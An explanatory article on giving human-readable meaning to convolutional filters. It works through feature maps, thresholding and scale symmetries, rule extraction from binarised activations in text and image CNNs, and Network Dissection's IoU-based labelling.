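# Giving Human-Readable Meaning to Convolutional Filters, and What On/Off Analysis of Their Activations Loses

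## What a convolutional filter computes and why its output carries no concept of its own

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across an image, a text or some other ordered input. Researchers introduced the design in the 1980s to exploit translation symmetry. A cat looks the same on either side of a picture, so the network can apply the same weights everywhere. Each filter outputs an array of real numbers. To explain in words why a network put a picture in one class rather than another, people either attach a human concept such as "bed" or "road" to a filter, or reduce the filter's output to on or off and extract logical rules from the bits ("if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off, the picture shows a street"). Many projects do both. Both methods reduce an array of numbers to something much smaller, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do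 by hand.

### From pixels to a feature map

A filter covers a small window of the input. At each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. In notation close to that of Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, the result of filter $j$ at position $p$ is

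$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_{u}\sum_{k} K_{jk}(u)\,h_k(p+u),$$

where $u$ runs over the cells of the window, $k$ runs over the input channels, $h_k$ is the content of channel $k$, and $K_{jk}(u)$ is a weight. A colour photograph has three channels. A deeper layer has as many channels as the layer below has filters, so a filter there is really a stack of small grids, one for each array that it reads. (Strictly the operation is a cross-correlation, and the name "convolutional layer" is a misnomer, according to *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Everybody uses it anyway.)

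The network then applies an activation function to every $z_j(p)$. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The resulting array is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation.

Take a filter two cells high and two wide, with −1 in both cells of its left column, +1 in both cells of its right column and a bias of −1. Slide it over a patch of three rows and five columns that contains a bright vertical bar:

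$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&3&3&0\\0&0&3&3&1\\0&1&3&3&3\end{bmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{filter, bias}}\;
\begin{bmatrix}-1&5&-1&-6\\0&4&-1&-3\end{bmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;
\begin{bmatrix}0&5&0&0\\0&4&0&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

The 5 comes from the window where both rows are 0 and 3: (3 − 0) + (3 − 0) − 1 = 5. At the bar's right edge the brightness falls, so the sum is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The feature map therefore marks only the bar's left edge.

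"Left-edge filter" is a fair name for this filter, but a person came up with it by looking at four weights. A 3×3 filter that takes 512 feature maps as input has 4,608 weights, too many for anyone to name the filter by inspecting them.

### Pooling, and one number for a whole map

Most networks shrink their feature maps by pooling, which replaces a neighbourhood of activations with its maximum or average. In *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), for example, 2 × 2 pooling turns a 6 × 4 grid into a 3 × 2 grid. Pooling treats each feature map separately, and it makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the input, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains. In the example above, 2 × 2 max pooling gives 5 for the left half of the map and 0 for the right half, while average pooling gives 2.25 and 0. Global pooling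 treats the whole map as a single neighbourhood, which gives a maximum of 5 and an average of 1.125.

An analyst who wants to declare a filter "on" for a given picture has to do something similar, because a threshold needs one number to act on. That number is the map summary. Candidates include the mean, the maximum, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They can disagree badly. Compare two 2 × 2 maps, written out as lists:

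| Feature map | Mean | L1 norm | Maximum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

With a threshold of 5 on the maximum or the L2 norm, the filter is on for the first map and off for the second. No threshold on the mean or the L1 norm can separate the two maps. After ReLU no activation is negative, so the L1 norm is the mean times the number of positions, which is constant for maps of the same size. Concentrating the same total activation in fewer positions raises the L2 norm, and raises the maximum more sharply.

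Which summary is right depends on what the rest of the network does with the map. Call the layers that turn the last feature maps into class scores the head. The architecture that Deng and colleagues analyse ends in global average pooling followed by a weighted sum, so its output is

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_k a_k \cdot \mathrm{mean}(h_k).$$

With this head, the two maps in the table contribute equally to the score. An analyst who thresholds the maximum would record a difference between the two pictures that has no effect on the score. If the head begins with global max pooling instead, the score depends on the difference between maxima of 8 and 2, which the L1 norm does not capture. Many classifiers flatten the pooled maps into one long vector before the first fully connected layer, so position matters too. All four summaries are identical for (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8), although a flattening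 head can weight the two corners differently.

### Nothing in training attaches a word

Supervised training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's prediction lies from the correct answer. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the loss as a composition of two functions: the network $f$ maps parameters $\theta$ and input $x$ to a prediction, and a discrepancy $c$ compares this prediction with the label $y$,

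$$L(\theta; x, y) = c\big(f(\theta, x),\, y\big).$$

The feature maps do not appear in $c$. Training changes a filter only through its effect on the final prediction, and no term rewards a filter for matching an English noun, or for matching only one. A filter may therefore respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) assume one concept per filter in *ERIC*, their method for extracting logic programs from filters, but acknowledge that the true relation may be many-to-many.

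The activations may still hold information about human concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this in their 2021 paper *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. They generated simplified pictures of trains and trained three convolutional networks, each on 25,000 pictures, to recognise one type of train each. Each network reached about 99% accuracy. Each type was defined in terms of smaller concepts, such as a passenger car, which is a wagon with at least one circle inside. The pictures also had labels for these smaller concepts, but training used only the labels for the three types.

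The researchers then trained small additional classifiers to predict eleven concepts from each network's activations, using 800 labelled pictures per classifier. The classifiers were generally most accurate for concepts relevant to the network's task. The concept of an open-roofed car was not relevant to any of the three tasks, and the classifiers could not extract it from any of the networks.

So the networks carried information about passenger cars without receiving the term. The researchers supplied it through a vocabulary they wrote and extra labelled examples. They read the fully connected part of each network, where a classifier can draw on many activations at once, so the result does not show whether any single filter corresponds to any single concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare the choice of vocabulary to the choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates, since either system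 can describe the same geometry and the geometry does not determine which to use.

Older work on extracting rules had an easier start because the hidden units already had names. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) deals with networks that researchers built from existing domain knowledge, so a hidden unit stood for a named proposition before training. Almost every extraction method of the time assumed that training would not significantly change what the units meant, and on that assumption the original names still applied in the extracted rules. The filters of an ordinary convolutional network start from random numbers, so they have no original names to keep.

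### Order and scale are free

If two filters in a layer, say 3 and 54, swap places along with their biases and the next layer's weights for their feature maps, every value from the next layer onward stays the same. Zhao and colleagues trace this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with $c$ filters has $c!$ such orderings, and Deng and colleagues give a figure of about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ for a hidden layer of 128 units.

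A filter's number therefore identifies it only within one trained copy of the network. A second training run may produce a counterpart of filter 54 under a different number, or no clear counterpart, so a table of labels for the first network can't be applied to the second. This affects extracted rules, which in their raw form contain only filter numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes how researchers add the words afterwards.

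The size of an activation turns out to be almost as arbitrary. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 makes its whole feature map ten times larger, so the 5 and the 4 in the bar example become 50 and 40. Dividing the next layer's weights for that map by 10 cancels the change. This also works with max or average pooling between the layers, because both scale by the same factor. The original and rescaled networks give the same output for every possible input, even though the filter's activation is 5 in one and 50 in the other. A statement such as "this filter fired at 5" is therefore meaningless unless we know what is normal for that filter.

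The argument needs a positive $c$, because ReLU treats the two signs differently, and it fails for activation functions such as the sigmoid. It still holds, with some complications, for networks that use residual connections or batch normalisation. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, and Deng and colleagues show that the channels on either side of such a shortcut must then share one ordering and one set of scale factors, so a researcher can rescale the whole chain of blocks but not one block alone. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any scaling of the incoming weights. But the layer normally then multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned shift, and a researcher can rescale those two numbers instead.

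All this has a direct consequence for thresholds. Let a filter have map summaries of 1, 2, 4 and 5 on four training pictures, with a mean of 3. Consider a fixed threshold of 4.5 and a threshold equal to the filter's own mean, and rescale the filter by various factors:

| Scale factor | Summaries | On at fixed threshold 4.5 | On at the filter's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | fourth picture | third and fourth |
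| 10 | 10, 20, 40, 50 | all four | third and fourth |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | none | third and fourth |

The network computes the same function in every row. The fixed threshold turns the filter on for all the pictures or for none, depending on a factor that has no bearing on any prediction. The relative threshold is immune, since for a summary $s$ with training mean $\bar{s}$ and any positive multiple $m$,

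$$c\,s > m\,(c\,\bar{s}) \iff s > m\,\bar{s}.$$

A fixed percentile of the filter's own summaries also works, as does their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Zero is the only constant threshold unaffected by rescaling, because zero times $c$ is still zero. ERIC sets each filter's threshold at the mean norm of that filter's output over the training pictures, so rescaling doesn't change its bits either. This means the bits don't depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but the threshold may still be far from the level at which the head's decision changes.

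Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only ways to rearrange a ReLU network without changing its function, at least among transformations that work across the whole space of weights and meet a smoothness condition. In a network with no activation function, as Zhao and colleagues explain, one can mix the hidden units by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer, so the individual units are an arbitrary choice of axes. ReLU generally prevents such mixing. This supports labelling single filters, because although their order and scale are arbitrary, the set of filters is not just one of infinitely many equivalent choices of axes. The Network Dissection project investigated experimentally whether those axes also line up with human concepts better than other directions do.

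*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with one hidden layer and more units than the function requires. Besides rescaling a unit, one can leave the function unchanged by splitting a unit into duplicates that together make the same contribution to the output, or by adding units whose contributions are zero or cancel one another. For the XOR problem (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), the paper presents wide ReLU networks that compute the same function even though the patterns of similarity between inputs in their hidden layers are nearly uncorrelated. If large convolutional networks contain anything similar, a filter could fire reliably on one recognisable thing, and so deserve its label, but have no influence on any prediction.

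Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which this freedom disappears. Among equivalent networks, the one with the smallest weights scales each feature according to its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training roughly towards that network, so the scale of a trained filter is probably less arbitrary than the symmetry alone would allow. But the scale still depends on the optimiser and the penalty, neither of which has anything to do with a concept.

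### Bits, literals and rule sets

Binarisation replaces the map summary $s$ of a filter with a bit: on if $s$ exceeds the threshold, off if it does not. A literal is the statement that a given filter is on, or the negation of that statement. A rule joins literals with "and" and names a conclusion, for example

$$\text{on}_{12} \wedge \neg\,\text{on}_{40} \rightarrow \text{street}.$$

Negated literals are useful because the absence of a pattern can be as informative as its presence. Townsend and colleagues point out that earlier graph-based explanations could express only positive conditions. A rule set is a collection of rules with a convention for inputs that match none of them. It replaces the layers above the binarised filters. Everything below remains an ordinary network of real-valued arithmetic, which the rules do not explain.

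Accuracy and fidelity measure how well the replacement works. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the rule set classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original network, right or wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the network is right on 90 pictures out of 100, and a rule set agrees with it on 90. The rule set's accuracy can then be anywhere from 80%, if all ten disagreements fall on pictures the network got right, to 100%, if they all fall on its mistakes. Similarly, a rule set that matches the network's 90% accuracy may disagree with it on as many as 20 pictures. Accuracy matters if the rules will classify inputs in the network's place. Only fidelity is evidence of how the network decides, and even then the rules may reach the same answers in a different way.

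The standard classification of rule-extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and construct rules that relate its inputs to its outputs. TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), queries the network and grows a decision tree from the responses. Decompositional methods extract separate rules for parts of the network and combine them. Alexander and Mozer describe the underlying step as converting each unit's weights or activities from continuous quantities into discrete symbolic descriptions. Eclectic methods combine elements of both approaches.

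A rule about the brightness of pixel (14, 92) doesn't help anyone understand how a network classifies pictures, so researchers have a strong reason to use filters inside the network as conditions instead of input pixels. Townsend and colleagues call ERIC mostly decompositional and partly pedagogical, because it extracts rules for some of the convolutional layers and for the output layer and leaves the rest as a black box.

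Early decompositional methods usually assumed that a hidden unit was close to fully on or fully off. This can be nearly true for a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. ReLU output has no upper limit, so a filter that is on may have a summary value just above its threshold or fifty times as high, and both values are reduced to the same bit.

### A decision that no rule over the bits can copy

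Suppose two filters have map summaries $a$ and $b$, and the head computes the score $2a - 3b$, where a positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. Each filter counts as on when its summary is above 1. An input with $(a, b) = (4, 2)$ scores 8 − 6 = 2 and goes to class A, while an input with $(2, 4)$ scores 4 − 12 = −8 and goes to class B. Both inputs become (on, on). A rule set that receives only these bits must give both inputs the same answer, so it contradicts the network on one of them. Better rule learning, longer rules or better labels for the two filters cannot fix this.

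Like (on, on), the patterns (on, off) and (off, off) do not determine the sign of the score. The inputs $(4, 0)$ and $(1.2, 1)$ are both (on, off), but their scores are 8 and −0.6. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both (off, off), but their scores are 2 and −3. Only (off, on) determines the sign, because the score is always below −1 when $a$ is at most 1 and $b$ is above 1.

With both thresholds set to 3, the input $(4, 2)$ becomes (on, off) and $(2, 4)$ becomes (off, on), so the two can be distinguished by a rule. But doubling the inputs to $(8, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$ makes both (on, on) again, although their scores are 4 and −16. The score is zero on the line $2a = 3b$, which runs diagonally across the plane, whereas thresholds divide the plane only along horizontal and vertical lines. However high the thresholds are, the region above both contains points on either side of the diagonal. A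 good choice of thresholds can make such collisions rare in a particular set of pictures, which may be enough in practice.

How much a given binarisation costs is something one can count before extracting a single rule. Group the pictures by their pattern of bits. Within a group the rule set can give only one answer, so the best it can do is to side with the network's most frequent answer there. For $N$ pictures, with $n_{q,y}$ the number that have bit pattern $q$ and that the network assigns to class $y$, the fidelity of any rule set over those bits is at most

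$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\max_{y}\, n_{q,y}.$$

If two filters are both on for 100 pictures and the network puts 70 of those pictures in class A, a rule set that uses only these two on/off values can match the network on at most 70 of them.

More filters raise this ceiling. Ten bits allow 1,024 patterns, and with several hundred filters nearly every training picture may have its own pattern, which puts the ceiling close to 100% on those pictures. A rule set could then reach the ceiling by listing the pictures one at a time, but it would explain nothing and would fail on new pictures. Townsend and colleagues note that turning continuous values into discrete ones loses information, and that methods tend to give up fidelity to make their explanations more readable.

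## Reading text filters through max-pooling

Filters are easiest to name in networks that classify text, because the input already consists of words. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied a common design with a single convolutional layer. The network turns each word into an embedding, a vector of learned numbers (50 per word in their models), and slides filters two, three or four words wide along the text. Global max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest value, and a linear layer turns these values into class scores. Because the linear layer receives only the maximum, an analyst doesn't have to choose how to summarize a filter's activation map. The maximum also comes from one identifiable n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*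 (2021) uses this link to trace pooled values back to n-grams, and explains the layers above with local linear models.

Take the review "my old radio still works great" and a filter three words wide. The filter has separate weights for each of its three places, which Jacovi and colleagues call slots. A word's score in a slot is the inner product of its embedding with that slot's weights, and the three scores add up to the activation. With invented numbers:

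| Window | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my old radio | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| old radio still | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| radio still works | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| still works great | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The filter passes on 5.3, from the words "still works great". If the review were instead "my old radio never works", with "never" scoring −2 in the second slot and −0.5 in the third, the three windows would score 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4. The filter would then pass on 0.6, from "my old radio". That phrase contains nothing about the reviewer's opinion, and max-pooling would select it only because every text has a highest-scoring window.

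### A threshold for each filter

Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the usual view of these networks, in which each pooled value ideally specialises in one kind of predictor and the maximum picks out the most important instance. Jacovi and colleagues refined this view by distinguishing deliberate n-grams, which a filter scores highly, from accidental ones like "my old radio". They assumed each filter has a threshold between the two kinds and looked for it as follows.

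The linear layer gives each filter one weight per class, and the class with the largest weight is the filter's own class. The researchers ran the network over a set of texts and recorded, for every filter, the pooled value and whether the network's prediction matched the filter's class. The purity of filter $j$ at threshold $t$ is the share of matches among texts whose pooled value $p_j$ reaches $t$:

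$$\text{purity}_j(t)=\frac{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t \text{ and a matching prediction}\}}{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t\}}.$$

The threshold is the lowest value that gives a purity of 0.75, where purity is the share of texts at or above that value whose prediction matches. Suppose eight texts have pooled values of 0.6, 1.1, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.9, 4.6 and 5.3, and the prediction matches for 1.1, 3.0, 4.6 and 5.3. Purity is 4/8 at 0.6, 3/5 at 2.4 and 3/4 at 3.0, so the threshold is 3.0. The text at 3.9 stays above the threshold even though its prediction doesn't match. Only the order of the values matters, so rescaling the filter selects the same texts.

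The networks classified reviews as positive or negative in three datasets: about 10,000 short film reviews (MR), 225,000 Amazon electronics reviews (Elec) and 598,000 Yelp business reviews. To test the thresholds, the researchers set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero and left the others unchanged. On MR this discarded roughly 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on Elec were similar. For one filter it discarded 99.99% of the values, again without loss of accuracy, so that filter contributed very little to the classification.

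This is good evidence that the network can do without the low values, but much weaker evidence for on/off analysis, because values above the threshold kept their sizes. Nobody tested replacing 3.1 and 5.3 with the same number. Purity also measures a filter's agreement with the final prediction rather than its influence on it, and a filter can agree with a prediction that other filters determined. Jacovi and colleagues expect this correlation to weaken as the number of filters grows, and they advise choosing the purity level separately for each model and dataset.

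Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, doubted that the size of a value says much about its importance in text. They replaced the maximum with the second-highest value, the third-highest and so on, and found that accuracy varied arbitrarily. This result doesn't contradict the threshold experiment if each version was trained separately, because a network trained with second-highest values can adjust its filters so that those values carry useful information. Jacovi and colleagues, by contrast, removed values from networks that had already learned to use the maximum.

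### What the words in a window contribute

The slot scores add up to the activation, apart from a bias that is the same for every window. Jacovi and colleagues used them to compare the highest-scoring n-gram in real text with the highest-scoring one that could be built from the vocabulary. For one Elec filter, the best real phrase was "still working perfect", with slot scores of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 and a total of 6.42. Picking the top word for each slot gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0 but which customers are unlikely to write. Averaged over the filters, the best real n-grams scored 30% below the best possible ones.

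So a list of the top words per slot is a poor description of a filter. The same Elec filter gives high scores to "crt" and "dhcp", and to "england" in the third slot. Jacovi and colleagues explain such entries by the training data: a word that rarely or never appears beside other high-scoring words seldom gets through max-pooling, so its score has no consequences and is essentially random. (They also point out that someone could insert odd phrases of this kind to push a filter beyond its normal range and mislead the classifier, but they did not try it.)

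One reason real phrases leave some slots weak is that a filter may respond to several families of n-grams, each with its own strong slots. The researchers grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their slot scores, using mean shift, a clustering algorithm that needs no preset number of clusters. The n-grams for one Yelp filter split into two clusters, with 83% in one and 17% in the other. The larger cluster held phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", with scores rising from the first slot to the third. The smaller held phrases beginning with "go wrong", which scored highly in the first two slots and close to zero, on average, in the third. "Go wrong" counts as praise because people on Yelp mostly write it after "can't" or "won't".

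Whether this makes the filter polysemantic depends on how narrowly one defines a meaning. The linear layer receives a single number from the filter, whichever family produced it, so both families push the prediction the same way. The label "phrases that appear in favourable reviews" covers both families, while a label such as "intensifier plus praise" covers only one. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often behave like this, but they support the claim with an example rather than a count of filters.

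The other reason is that a slot may serve to exclude words. The researchers searched for low-scoring n-grams that differ from a high-scoring one by a single word. For one Elec filter, "is extremely useful" scores 9.5 and "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.4 in the second slot. If an n-gram would pass the threshold without its negative slot score but fails with it, they conclude that the filter is suppressing that n-gram. A high activation therefore gives information about absent words as well as present ones. This applies only within the window, so a "not" four words earlier has no effect on a filter three words wide.

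Jacovi and colleagues therefore describe each filter by its class, its threshold (with purity and coverage), and its clusters, each with typical n-grams and their suppressed variants. People still have to judge whether the description makes sense. In *FIND* (2020), a method for debugging text classifiers, users look at a word cloud for each learned feature and say which class it fits. They can switch off features that seem irrelevant or point to the wrong class, and the last layer is then trained further.

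### Word lists as rules

Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, moved from describing filters to writing them as rules. He trained networks on IMDB film reviews, with 500 filters for each window width from one to five words. For every slot of every filter, he took the highest-scoring words. He read max-pooling as "there exists", meaning that the feature is on if the review contains the right words anywhere.

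He read wider filters in two ways. The "and" reading requires a review to contain an n-gram made of one listed word per slot, while the "or" reading treats each slot as a separate one-word filter. Each feature counted as a vote for positive or negative, depending on the sign of its output weight in the network, and the majority decided the label. In a second experiment he discarded the network's output weights and trained a new linear classifier on the same on/off features.

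| Accuracy (%) by greatest width | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 83.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| "And" votes | 83.0 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| "Or" votes | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| New classifier | 86.2 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.9 |

With one-word filters, using the votes lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. By width five the gap is 5.8 points, because only the network improves. Libovický concludes that the one-word filters matter most and that neither reading of the wider ones is entirely correct. The random slot scores that Jacovi and colleagues found probably explain part of the gap. One of Libovický's three-word filters has "heather", "boredom" and "pasolini" as the top words of one slot, and a film review seems unlikely to use them interchangeably.

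He also claims the new classifier fully recovers the network's performance. But at width one it beats the network by 2.8 points, and its weights come from the training labels, so its accuracy shows only that the extracted words are useful for judging reviews. Libovický gives no fidelity figures. His check of the words themselves is more convincing. About 60% of them appear in a published lexicon of positive and negative words, and for those words the sign of the network's weight agrees with the lexicon more than 99% of the time.

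Other experiments also suggest that accuracy depends mostly on single words. When Madasu and Rao shuffled the words of film reviews, accuracy fell only slightly, and it did not fall at all when the windows were as long as the sentence. Marzban and Crick, in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data* (2021), used a deeper network with two convolutional layers and local pooling, again on IMDB. They shuffled the positions within each filter of the trained first layer, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. Accuracy was 81.4%, against 83.2% for the original. A model trained on only the 5% of the vocabulary that was most important according to their filters reached 82.5%. Calling a wide text filter an n-gram detector may therefore overstate what it detects, even when the n-gram that produces the maximum is easy to read.

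### A staircase between the filters and the head

Guido Bologna's method keeps more of each activation. He inserts a staircase function between the pooled values and the head, as Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, describe. With $\Theta$ steps between $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$, it rounds a value $x$ down to the nearest step:

$$S(x)=A_{\min}+\left\lfloor \Theta\,\frac{x-A_{\min}}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}\right\rfloor\frac{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}{\Theta}.$$

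With 50 steps between 0 and 1, for example, 0.287 becomes 0.28. The rest of the head keeps its trained weights. Bologna calls such a network a discretised interpretable multilayer perceptron, or DIMLP. Its answer can change only when at least one filter's value moves to a different step, so the edges of the steps are the only possible thresholds. An algorithm builds a decision tree that agrees with the network on all the training examples, turns each path through the tree into a rule, and removes unnecessary conditions and rules.

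For the head that computes $2a-3b$, thresholds at every whole number distinguish the inputs (4, 2) and (2, 4), which a single threshold of 1 could not do. The boxes can still only approximate the diagonal boundary with a zigzag, and a closer fit requires more boxes.

Bologna first applied the method to text, using 10,662 short film reviews and 40 filters for each width from one to three words. The network classified 74.1% of the test reviews correctly and the rules 73.7%, and the rules matched the network's classifications about 95% of the time. Decision trees trained directly on the same pooled values classified at most 68.6% correctly. But Bologna needed more than 550 rules, with about 5,000 conditions in total.

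A condition such as "filter 74 is at least 0.185" has no obvious meaning, but because a vocabulary is finite, Bologna could run every two-word phrase in the data through the filter and list the 1,218 that satisfied it. The rule containing this condition came from a smaller network. It also had five conditions requiring other filters to stay low, which excluded 12,730 two-word phrases. The rule was right on 88.1% of the test reviews it covered. One of its mistakes was on a review that called a film "not very compelling", because a two-word window containing "very compelling" leaves out the "not". Few people would read a list of 12,730 phrases, but they can see from the phrases in a particular review why the rule failed.

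### From n-grams to patches

With global max-pooling, an image filter's maximum also comes from one position, and so from one patch of the picture. Jacovi and colleagues say their findings about thresholds apply to any network with this kind of pooling, although they tested only text. The score can be split exactly into the contributions of individual inputs only in the first layer, because deeper filters take the output of other filters, after ReLU, as input. Bologna's exhaustive list has no counterpart for images, because nobody can list all possible patches.

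Many image networks also pool only locally. Bologna and Fossati trained one to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). It passes 512 values from 32 filters to the head, or 16 positions per filter, so each condition in a rule refers to a filter at a particular position. With 100 steps, they extracted 1,570 rules with an average of 11.6 conditions. Fidelity was 98.27%, and the rules classified 97.82% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.39% for the network. These scores are slightly inflated because, when rules that apply to the same picture disagree, the researchers count the answer as correct if any of those rules proposes the network's class.

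To relate the rules about filters to the image, the researchers treated each rule as a new classification problem (does the rule apply or not?) and put another staircase directly after the pixels. The most widely applicable rule, which covered 2,479 training digits, became 157 rules about the brightness of individual pixels. For the digit 8, the researchers recognised that many of the pixels the algorithm had found lay in the lower hole.

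Pixel rules can be useful even without names. On photographs of skin lesions, shrunk to 28 × 28 grey pixels, the method gave 222 rules over filters with 94.5% fidelity. Some of the resulting pixel rules for "benign" depended on the top left corner of the picture, far from the lesion. Bologna and Fossati found that many benign training pictures were dark there and suggested that the way the photographs were taken might be the cause. They could only hope that doctors would recognise something relevant in the pixels inside the lesions.

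In December 2025 the same group (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues) replaced many of the pixels with patches in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*. They trained one network to predict the class from a 7 × 7 pixel patch and a second to classify the whole picture from these predictions and the pixels. Their rules explain the second network. On MNIST they extracted 1,825 rules with a fidelity of 99.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they needed 22,233 rules and fidelity was 76.55%. They count a picture as agreement if no rule applies to it, which was the case for 24.42% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Among the pictures with at least one applicable rule, agreement was only about 69%.

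The words in these rules' conditions are the names of the ten classes. One rule for "truck" requires a certain probability of "frog" in a patch at the front of the vehicle. Boutay and colleagues suspect the patch's brown, grey and blue colours are responsible.

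## Labelling filters by overlap with annotated image regions: Network Dissection and Net2Vec

A network that recognises bedrooms may depend on beds and lamps, but its training labels don't name either. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for filters that respond to such objects. They compared two copies of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. One had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, and the other to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

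The researchers first deleted objects one at a time from correctly classified scenes, always choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained almost to the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at the 60 pictures that activated each filter most strongly, cropped to the regions responsible. They named the common theme and marked the pictures that didn't fit it. For about 60% of the filters in each layer, at least 75% of the pictures fitted the theme.

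The last convolutional layer of the scene network has 256 filters. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of filters per object correlated more closely with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in pictures (0.54). That makes sense if training changes filters only through their effect on the prediction.

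### Network Dissection step by step

Hiring people to look at every filter becomes expensive for large networks, and they see only the pictures that activate the filter most. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with Broden, a dataset that merges five collections of pictures in which people had already outlined or labelled things. Broden covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture. Software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names.

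The method labels filter $k$ as follows:

1. Run the network on every picture and record the filter's activation at every position of every feature map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of these positions, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotation, using bilinear interpolation to fill in values between neighbouring positions.
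4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the filter's mask $M_k(x)$ for picture $x$.
5. For every concept $c$, compare the masks with the annotated regions $L_c(x)$ by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Label the filter with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided this exceeds 0.04.

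The sums include only pictures with at least one label from the same category as $c$, because some of the original collections have no labels for, say, materials. Here is an invented example with four pictures and the concept "lamp", where all areas are in pixels:

| Picture | Mask | Lamp | Shared | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 900 | 240 | 960 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 160 | 440 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
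| 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 1,800 | 400 | 2,000 |

The IoU is 400/2,000 = 0.20, five times the minimum, so the filter is labelled a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher. It gets this label even though it fired on something else in the third picture and missed the lamp in the fourth. If "table" scored 0.09, it would also pass the minimum, but the method keeps only the top-scoring label.

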